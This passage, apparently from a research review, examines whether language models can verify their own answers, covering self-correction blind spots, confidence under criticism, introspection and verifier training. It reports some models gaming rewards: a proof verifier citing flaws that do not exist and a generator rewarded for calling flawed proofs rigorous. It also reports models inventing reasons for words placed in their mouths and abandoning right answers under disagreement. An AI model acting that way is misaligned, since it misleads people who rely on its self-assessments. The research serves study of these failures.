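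Another test used weekly music charts, where only one song can hold a given position. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random top-ten song. Their verdicts seem to depend partly on how strongly a song is associated with a position, and less on whether it held that position in the week in question.

### When generation outruns verification

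Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Davidson and colleagues cite Peter West and colleagues' work on a "generative AI paradox", in which models produce things they seem unable to assess. ChatGPT's verdict of "False" about 7 + 8 is a small example. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar failure inside four small models.

One study gave four models short word problems with an error inserted in the solution, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models often detected the error. But when the final answer repeated it, so that Jane also had 16 apples, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly classified only 12% of pairs of wrong and right solutions, and usually called the wrong ones valid. Yet all four models could complete "5 + 8 =" correctly every time.

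The researchers found that the models relied on what they call consistency heads, attention components that check whether the digits in the sum match those in the final answer. These heads don't check whether either number is right. When the researchers replaced the activations of six such heads with activations from a problem whose numbers did not match, Qwen detected many more of the repeated errors.

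The model did its checking mainly in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher ones. The model had therefore finished checking before it had worked out the sum. To make the sum available during checking, the researchers copied an activation from layer 22 into layer 1. Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked decline on the other problems.

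This is some of the clearest evidence that answering and checking can be different operations, because the researchers located both and showed that connecting them changes the verdict. But it covers only single-digit addition in small models, and the checking doesn't fit Lonergan's notion of judgment well, because a solution whose two numbers match is coherent but can still be false.

### Two operations or one that depends on wording

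One reading is that a model has a single body of knowledge and uses it in two ways, to produce answers and to assess them. The arithmetic circuits support this reading, and so does *Inside-Out*, where the ranking of answers did not match the probability of producing them. On the other reading, a model only continues text, and "What is the capital?" and "Is Sydney the capital?" are two prompts that lead to different continuations.

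Good evidence also supports the second reading. In the RankAlign study, Rodriguez and colleagues worded the category questions in several ways, and the correlation between Gemma's answers and verdicts ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 before any training, even though the facts and the model stayed the same. Mancoridis and Hitzig found stable contradictions, which are consistent with this reading. They repeated each test with identical prompts, so a model that is sensitive to wording would give the same contradictory replies each time.

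The two readings overlap, because a change of wording can cause a model to use different internal components, and any separate operation has to be triggered by something in the text. The case for a separate act of judgment depends on whether many different requests for a verdict trigger the same operation, and whether that operation draws on information that did not determine the answer.

Researchers could test whether wording alone explains the disagreement. They would score the same candidate answers using two wordings of the open question and two wordings of the request for a verdict, after correcting for how common each answer is. Suppose scores from the two open questions correlate at 0.8, and so do scores from the two requests for a verdict. If only wording matters, scores from an open question and a request for a verdict should also correlate at about 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 would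 mean that switching from answering to judging has an effect beyond the change in wording. That effect would be better evidence of judgment if the verdicts were also right more often than the answers when the two disagreed.

Interventions on a model's components could provide stronger evidence. If disabling one set of components damaged the model's verdicts but not its answers, and disabling another set did the reverse, it would be hard to argue that a single process produced both. The damage to verdicts would have to appear in arithmetic, history and medicine, however the request was worded. The arithmetic study comes closest to this, but its consistency heads compare digits and would be of little use for checking a fact such as the name of a capital city.

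Davidson and colleagues changed invented facts without telling their models that the old answers had become false. In another test, researchers could add explicit corrections for half of the changed facts and see whether the models stop accepting the old answers. If a verdict changes from "yes" to "no" while the model's probability of generating the old answer stays the same, a cut-off on that probability cannot explain the change.

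## Checking one's own answer and checking someone else's

The truth of an answer, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia," does not depend on who gave it, so a model that judged answers on the evidence would reach the same verdict whether the answer was its own or a user's. A model has no private memory of having written an answer. Mostly, the answer's place in the conversation and the prompt's description of it mark it as the model's own. Researchers can change both of these cues while keeping the answer the same.

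### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the model's turn or in the user's. In the first case, the model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?" already reads "The answer is 3", and the model continues from there. In the second, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a fresh reply. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions in which another language model had made a real mistake. Tsui measures the difference as

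blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's turn),

where accuracy is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the right final answer. In school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B did so 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% of the time when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The average accuracies were:

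| Problems | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Solutions with real mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would take an average of 64.5% down to about 7%. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. However, "Wait" often introduces a correction in ordinary writing, so it is not a neutral request to check. Because every planted answer was wrong, the scores also don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a right one.

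Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of example conversations, the median response contains no words like "Wait" or "However", while in two large sets of reasoning traces the medians are 30 and 170. Models with reasoning training also have little or no blind spot. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, nearly all of them about subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's turn. In school mathematics, accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, while accuracy with the error in the model's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The gain is still large, and it suggests that a model can have the ability to correct an error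 without having learned when to start.

The two conditions differ in who appears to have made the error and in whether the model has to respond. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but if its own turn already reads "The answer is 3", it can stop there, and nobody has asked it to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship. The tested models had not written the planted errors in either condition.

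An experiment on Llama's activations fits this caution. Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations for errors in the model's turn and those for errors in the user's turn, then used it to steer the model towards the user's side while it processed an error in its own turn. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 31.4% at the strongest setting, compared with 2.8% when the model was steered equally strongly in a random direction. At that strength, Llama occasionally opened a new reply before making the correction, as if its own text had become a user's message. The direction may therefore reflect whose turn it is to speak more than whose answer it is. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to prompt corrections in some other way.

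### Errors the models really made

Tsui also tested three small models on mistakes from their own earlier answers. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B had both the lowest rate, about six of 138 errors in one set of mathematics problems, and the highest, 14 of 130 factual errors. On another mathematics test, the models corrected 6–10% of their mistakes, or 10–13% with the hardest competition problems left out.

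The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected in their own turn. Their accuracy in that turn is therefore zero by definition, and the formula gives 100% if a model catches even one error in the user's turn. Tsui instead treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch but missed.

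Even that reading needs a comparison, because a model that tries a question again will sometimes get it right no matter whose answer it has just seen. In the earlier error-detection study, Gemma corrected roughly 16% of its trivia errors on a second attempt, even though the prompt called the answers its own. To show that attribution matters for natural errors, a researcher would have to request a second attempt both with the answer labeled as the model's own and with it labeled as someone else's.

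These results are better evidence about judgment than the blind spot is. When the error appeared in the user's message, Llama corrected 65% of the planted errors in school mathematics but only 4% to 11% of its own errors. A planted error usually conflicts with something the model has learned, while a model's own error often comes from a gap or misconception that is still there when it reviews the answer, and attributing the answer to someone else adds no new evidence. Some of Llama's own errors also came from harder problems, so shared misconceptions may not account for the whole difference.

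### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a formal explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state, h, and ask whether it grows or dies out as the model continues writing. To find out, they multiply together matrices that describe how strongly each state depends on the one before:

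F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1}

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly shrinks any disturbance toward zero. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists in the internal state the model uses for later predictions. They also claim that a word like "Wait" triggers correction if κ, the relative size of the word's effect on that state, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

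The theory is internally inconsistent. The proof of the second claim requires ρ + κ(1 + ρ) to be less than 1, so κ must be smaller than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), not greater. To explain the success of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use a ρ of 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, well below their κ of 0.243 for that word. But their first claim implies that there is no blind spot at that ρ, so "Wait" would have nothing to remove. For the two ordinary chat models they tested, they report ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31, which make the threshold negative, so any word should work.

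The theory also misdescribes the benchmark and the models. It treats an error in the model's turn as a disturbance to the internal state and an error in the user's turn as text, but Tsui inserted both as text. In the formula for J, a running total passes from one position in the text to the next, but in these models it builds up from layer to layer at each position.

The reported experiments do little to offset these problems. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any correction, but their figures for the individual models average about 36%. The 64.5% is also exactly the average Tsui reports for 14 models. Tsui's explanation has much better support, because changing the training data changed the blind spot.

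### Holding on to an answer and giving way to criticism

If much of the blind spot arises because models have no occasion to reconsider, explicitly inviting them to do so should help. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, a preprint later published as the journal article *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (2026). Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt showed it either this answer or "xx" in its place, and usually added advice from a fictitious second model, whose advice and stated accuracy the researchers could therefore set. Gemma then gave a final answer.

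Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, these rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 points too high on average, whereas its confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden. Seeing the answer should have made no difference, since Gemma had produced it from the same question and it added no new information.

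In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was not just copying what it saw. The planted answers resemble Tsui's trivial errors and also appeared in the model's own turn, yet Gemma usually corrected them when a new prompt gave it the chance. Some prompts included advice that favoured the right answer, which may have raised the figure. Still, the result suggests that the lack of an invitation explains a good part of the blind spot.

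When Kumaran and colleagues' prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma no longer tended to stick with it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This comes closer than Tsui's design to isolating authorship, although it varies only the stated author. Another model's answer would be new information and Gemma's own would not, so the other model's answer should have had more influence. Instead, seeing the answer made Gemma less likely to change it only when it was labelled as Gemma's own.

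Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one latitude, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma's confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.10 times as much after agreement. In the example, a drop 2.58 times too large would leave the model at about 0.37, and it would switch. Even an adviser with an accuracy of 50%, which carries no information in a choice between two options, changed Gemma's mind more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 0.77. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too.

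In these experiments, Gemma was answering again rather than judging its first answer, but models' judgments have a similar fault. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting an answer as someone else's reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. GPT-5.2 was also 8 to 22 points more confident in answers placed in its own turn.

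### Whether a model can tell that it meant its words

A model's turn can contain text that the model didn't write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote words into the turns of Claude models and then asked the models whether they had meant to say them. In one example, the model was asked what word came to mind when it read about a crooked painting, and Lindsey filled in "bread" as its reply. When asked whether it had meant this, the model typically called the word an accident.

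Lindsey then repeated the test while steering the model with the activation pattern for a particular concept, a method the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls concept injection. When he added the pattern for "bread" at positions before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it could make up a reason for choosing it.

The visible text and the word's position in the model's turn were the same in both cases, so conversational role cannot explain why the model disowned the word in one case and accepted it in the other. Its reply must have depended on the activations that came before the word. The signal may be simple, though. "Bread" is a very unlikely response to a crooked painting, and the injected pattern presumably made it more likely, so the model may have been comparing the word with what it was already likely to output.

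Such a comparison could help a model recognise its own answers, but not check whether they are true. Someone who wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia usually means to say it. The invented reasons also show that a model's explanation of why it gave an answer can be unreliable, even when the model has some information about whether it intended that answer.

### Whether another model could do as well

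Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a model's report about its internal states as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. To meet this standard when judging its own answers, a model must predict whether they are correct better than another model given the same text.

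Their own experiments tested sampling temperature instead of correctness. Four models each wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. When asked for a crazy sentence, they nearly always said "high", whatever the setting, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did. This is weak evidence about whether models can judge the correctness of their own answers, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities. The model can only guess the setting from the tokens it receives back.

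Earlier results are mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its output would be odd or even, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Song, Hu and Mahowald reply in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that such an advantage could come from other differences between the two models. They compared models that had nearly identical knowledge, without training them further. A model's stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, predicted its own probabilities for sentences no better than they predicted another model's.

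In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full sets of questions, the other model's activations usually worked just as well. But any two models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. This agreement could hide any private information a model has about its own correctness, because a sign that one model will succeed is also a good sign that the other will.

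The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions, closing about 5% of the distance between the best rival and a perfect score. In mathematics they had no advantage. The factual advantage is small. On trivia, Gemma 2 9B's own activations had an average AUROC of about 0.53, compared with about 0.50 for the best rival's, in a version of the test that included a larger rival.

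The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the advantage. Each model's activations contain signs of its own success, and on these questions, whenever one model succeeded, the other failed. This could mislead a probe that uses one model's activations to predict the other's success, but only if activations carry information specific to each model, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show. It is less clear that the models use this information. The probes read activations at the end of the question, before the model answered, so like Kadavath's P(IK), they predict whether a model will know the answer, not whether it can assess the one it gave.

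A separate act of judgment does not require privileged access. A teacher who marks an old exam paper without realising it is her own still judges the answers, though any colleague could do it equally well. Lonergan's account does not require privileged access either. Such access matters for claims about the one who answered, such as "I was guessing".

Privileged access would not establish a separate act of judgment. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 could report low confidence just by reading off that number. Another model that saw only the text would lack the number and might be worse at predicting that the answer was wrong. The first model would then have privileged access, but only to the signal used to select its answer.

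If a model's verdict draws on an evaluation stored in its activations, as the experiments on Gemma suggest, the model should have some advantage in judging its own answers, because another model has no access to those activations. Researchers could test this by having two models each judge both sets of answers, which would control for one model being the better judge overall. If each model's verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.80 on its own answers and 0.74 on the other's, general skill could not explain the pattern, but private information might. Each model could instead be better at judging the other's answers, because models with different training have different misconceptions, and one may catch errors that the other would repeat in its verdicts.

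## Training models to verify

When Tsui trained a model on examples that contained corrections, the model's blind spot shrank. Models may therefore check their answers poorly in part because their training never rewarded checking. Researchers have also rewarded checking directly, and their methods differ mainly in who or what grades the model's verdict.

### Verifiers that rank sampled answers

An early method used a second network to do the checking. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) started with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and about 7,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

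1. They trained a generator briefly on the worked solutions.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the generator, and labelled a solution right if its final answer was right.
3. They trained a separate verifier to predict that label, as a probability, after each token of a solution.

For a new problem, the generator produced 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With enough training data, this improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

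The verifier had learned to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer, which doesn't require following its argument. Some of the training solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, and the researchers labeled them correct. A large generator with a small verifier also worked much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy began to fall with more than 400 solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier overrates.

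A verifier that outputs only a number can't write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models both to solve problems and to verify answers by writing out their reasoning, followed by a verdict. Using these verifiers to pick the best of several answers raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4% on the problems Cobbe's group had collected, and from 5% to 45.3% on algorithmic tasks.

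### When only the answer earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers usually train reasoning models this way with a program as the grader. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the program gives 1 point if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens or weakens everything it wrote in an attempt according to

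advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

Here only the program grades the answer, and the model never has to say whether it is right. If the model writes "Let me check that", training makes that sentence more likely whenever the attempt ends in a right answer, whether or not the check helped. Useful checks should still become more common over many problems, because attempts that catch an error are more likely to end in a right answer. But the model can get the same reward by making fewer errors, without learning anything about checking.

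### When the verdict earns the reward

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training copies of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded some copies for right answers and others only for correctly judging whether one of their own attempts was right. They gave the second group equal numbers of right and wrong attempts to judge, so a copy that judged every attempt right would have earned only half the possible reward.

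They then measured accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the share of correct verdicts on solutions by a different model:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to verify | Verdicts before training | Verdicts, trained to answer | Verdicts, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
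| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to verify improved their answers about as much as training them to answer did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reverse does not hold. This is true of the two smaller models, but training the largest model to answer also produced most of the improvement in its verdicts. The comparison also means less for the smallest model, because training it to answer helped so little. On one set of problems, its accuracy when taking a majority vote among its answers rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

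Skill may transfer from verifying to answering because a model can verify an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Rewarding it for correct verdicts would then also reinforce correct solutions, but it can earn a reward for correct answers without ever giving a verdict. This would explain the asymmetry without any separate act of judgment. Chen and colleagues think instead that the models learn to notice errors as they go. As evidence, they cite a test in which GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems. A model trained to verify recovered from these mistakes much more often than one trained to answer. The models trained to verify also wrote less. The 7B version averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the copy trained to answer, but it scored lower on one of the hardest tests (11.7% against 18.1%).

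Adding verdicts to a majority vote gives better evidence of judgment. The vote already uses output consistency, so a verdict that improves on it must add other information. In the 1.5B model trained to verify, adding verdicts raised accuracy by 3.4, 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points on three tests and left a fourth unchanged. In the copy trained to answer, verdicts helped on one test and hurt on two. The first model's gains are small, though. The 3.4 points come from one problem and the 1.2 points from six.

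The training also left out the most informative errors. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem that a model got wrong on every attempt, because these were usually too hard to learn from. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would therefore never have been trained to reject that answer.

### A proof generator that grades itself

A program can't grade most proofs by comparing final answers, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), of the Chinese company DeepSeek, therefore trained a model, called a verifier, to grade proofs. It gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. Human experts had scored a set of proofs on this scale, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

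When a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn this reward in full by scoring it 0 for a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws in the verifier's report existed and justified its score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The reports' average quality, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate. Before this change, the verifier had been giving equally accurate scores for worse reasons, and in Lonergan's terms a correct "no" based on a nonexistent flaw is only a guess. But the verifier was trained to raise that same rating, so part of the rise could come from reports that fit the meta-verifier's grading rather than from better reports.

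Shao and colleagues then turned to the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier supplies the proof score, and the accuracy of the self-score is again 1 minus the distance between the two scores. If the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks, the rewards are:

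| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure always pays better than hiding it, and finding and repairing the flaw before finishing pays best of all.

The final model wrote and checked proofs. In the search that used the most compute, it kept refining a pool of proofs until one passed 64 of its own checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that training can reduce a model's tendency to endorse its own work, at least in mathematics.

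However, honesty here means agreement with the verifier, and the process gradually stopped involving people. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs automatically. It generated several reports on each proof, used a meta-verification vote to check any faults they mentioned, and gave the proof a 1 if no fault was confirmed. The labels agreed well with experts' opinions when the researchers checked them. But if every report misses a certain kind of flaw, proofs that contain it get a 1, and the generator earns a reward for calling them rigorous.

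### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true probability

The reward for self-scores also gives the model no incentive to express doubt. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that its proof deserves a 1 and a 30% chance that it deserves a 0. The expected accuracy of its self-score is 0.7 if it reports 1, 0.5 if it reports 0.5, and 0.3 if it reports 0. The model therefore does best by reporting 1, which doesn't reflect the 30% chance that the proof deserves a 0.

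Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, addressed the same problem for stated confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. They had a model state a confidence, q, with each answer, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

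p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p. The reward that remains, p², grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. A rule is "proper" if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Using the plain distance between q and c instead of its square would not be proper. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right:

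| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward with plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Some proper scoring rules, when combined with a reward for right answers, can give a model more for a deliberate error than for an honest attempt. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the model states a confidence of q. The logarithmic rule adds log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the answer is 50% likely to be right, the model's best expected total is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The Brier version avoids this because the model would receive an expected 0.25 for the honest attempt and 0 for the deliberate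 error.

A given answer is either right or wrong, so p has to describe the model's information, as the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and can't tell which ones does best by stating 0.6 every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If it could sort its answers into two equal groups, one 80% right and the other 40% right, it could get an average reward of 0.40. The rule therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but a model can get most of the reward by always stating its average success rate.

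Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs, often without the ones needed for the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

| Confidence signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
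| Answer probability, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Stated, Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it always reported 100% confidence. The Brier reward nearly eliminated this error with little loss of accuracy. On the training task, though, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the probability of the answer did in the other model, so there is no sign of a second source of information. Stated confidence did better on the other sets (0.68 against 0.60), which is more encouraging, though the two figures come from differently trained models.

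### Rewarding honesty about consistency

A model can also be trained to report how strongly it leans toward an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently they make the same claim across repeated samples. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 19 of 20 samples, the faithful confidence is 0.95, even though the capital is Canberra.

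The researchers defined faithfulness, F, as the share of sentences whose stated confidence came close enough to this target. They also asked the model to predict its own F, and scored the prediction:

Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)²

When an answer was more faithful than the other attempts at the same question, they multiplied the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose three of four sentences match, so F is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicted 0.25, a poor self-assessment, the multiplier is still 1.75. So part of any benefit could come from giving good answers nearly double weight, and the accuracy of the self-assessment could add less.

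Training with the multiplier made both models much more faithful. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten datasets, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with the multiplier but fell to 0.51 after training without it. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with the multiplier and to 0.77 without it. GPT-5 scored 0.61 without this training. The models had trained on only one of the ten datasets, so they had learned something general about reporting their own consistency.

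The reward included terms for accuracy and for calibration against the truth, but its main target was consistency, which Liu and colleagues explicitly distinguish from matching confidence to accuracy. Training for consistency is useful to a person who wants to know how firmly a model holds a view, but it is weak evidence of judgment because the model learns to report the kind of signal that a first-order account already assumes.

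### A verdict that nobody rewarded

A model can also learn to write verdicts on its own attempts when it is rewarded only for its answers. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on a puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, the model tried several combinations, wrote "(not 28)" after each failure, and wrote "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. It was rewarded only for a correct final equation and for the format of its reply, but it needed a way to decide when to stop searching, and these remarks showed that decision.

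The researchers found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads focused on the target number whenever the model reached it. When they switched these heads off each time the model was due to give a verdict, it almost always failed to mark a correct solution it had just written as correct, and kept searching. Switching off just three of them had the same effect. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could also make the model output a verdict of success when it had found no solution.

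A small set of components thus carries the verdict, and the verdict controls what the model does next. This is only partial evidence that answering and checking can fail separately, because the researchers switched the heads off only when a verdict was due. The model might also have needed those heads to find solutions.

The check is also simple. The target is in the prompt, so the heads only have to compare two numbers, much like the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in arithmetic. Lee and colleagues point out that many tasks require checking against general knowledge, which may work differently. In a larger reasoning model, a similar intervention usually led it to reject a correct solution and then correct itself with a sentence beginning "Wait". Other components must therefore contribute too. Switching off the 33 heads also disrupted verdicts in the original Qwen model,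 which suggests that training strengthened an existing mechanism.

### Whether written checks change anything

Reasoning models write many checks into their chains of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight such models did after reaching their first candidate answer to a mathematics problem. They compared successive candidate answers in 3,427 chains from each model. More than 90% of the further reflections ended with the same answer as before, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

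Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found much the same when they included checks on intermediate results. Between 85% and 95% of these checks only confirmed what the model had written. When the researchers detected a check that experience suggested was unnecessary and prompted the model to move on, the model used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

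Checks can be useful even when they confirm most answers. A perfect checker confirms every right answer, so a model that is right 95% of the time should confirm at least 95% of its answers. As with d′, the relevant measure is how often checks overturn wrong answers compared with right ones. However, both groups found that models checked more on easier problems, which is a poor use of effort if the purpose is to catch mistakes.

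The checks that do lead to corrections seem to be useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the role of each step in 1,260 reasoning chains. In these chains, models checked their work partway through about three times as often as they checked a final answer. When a check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrected ones were judged valid. These figures imply that both steps were judged valid in at least 48% of cases, even though one was supposed to correct the other. A step can follow logically from a bad assumption, so some corrections may have fixed something other than the step itself.

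The reasoning models' short remarks, such as "Looks good", also helped distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Steps the models approved were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they were unsure about and 45.6% for steps they doubted or rejected.

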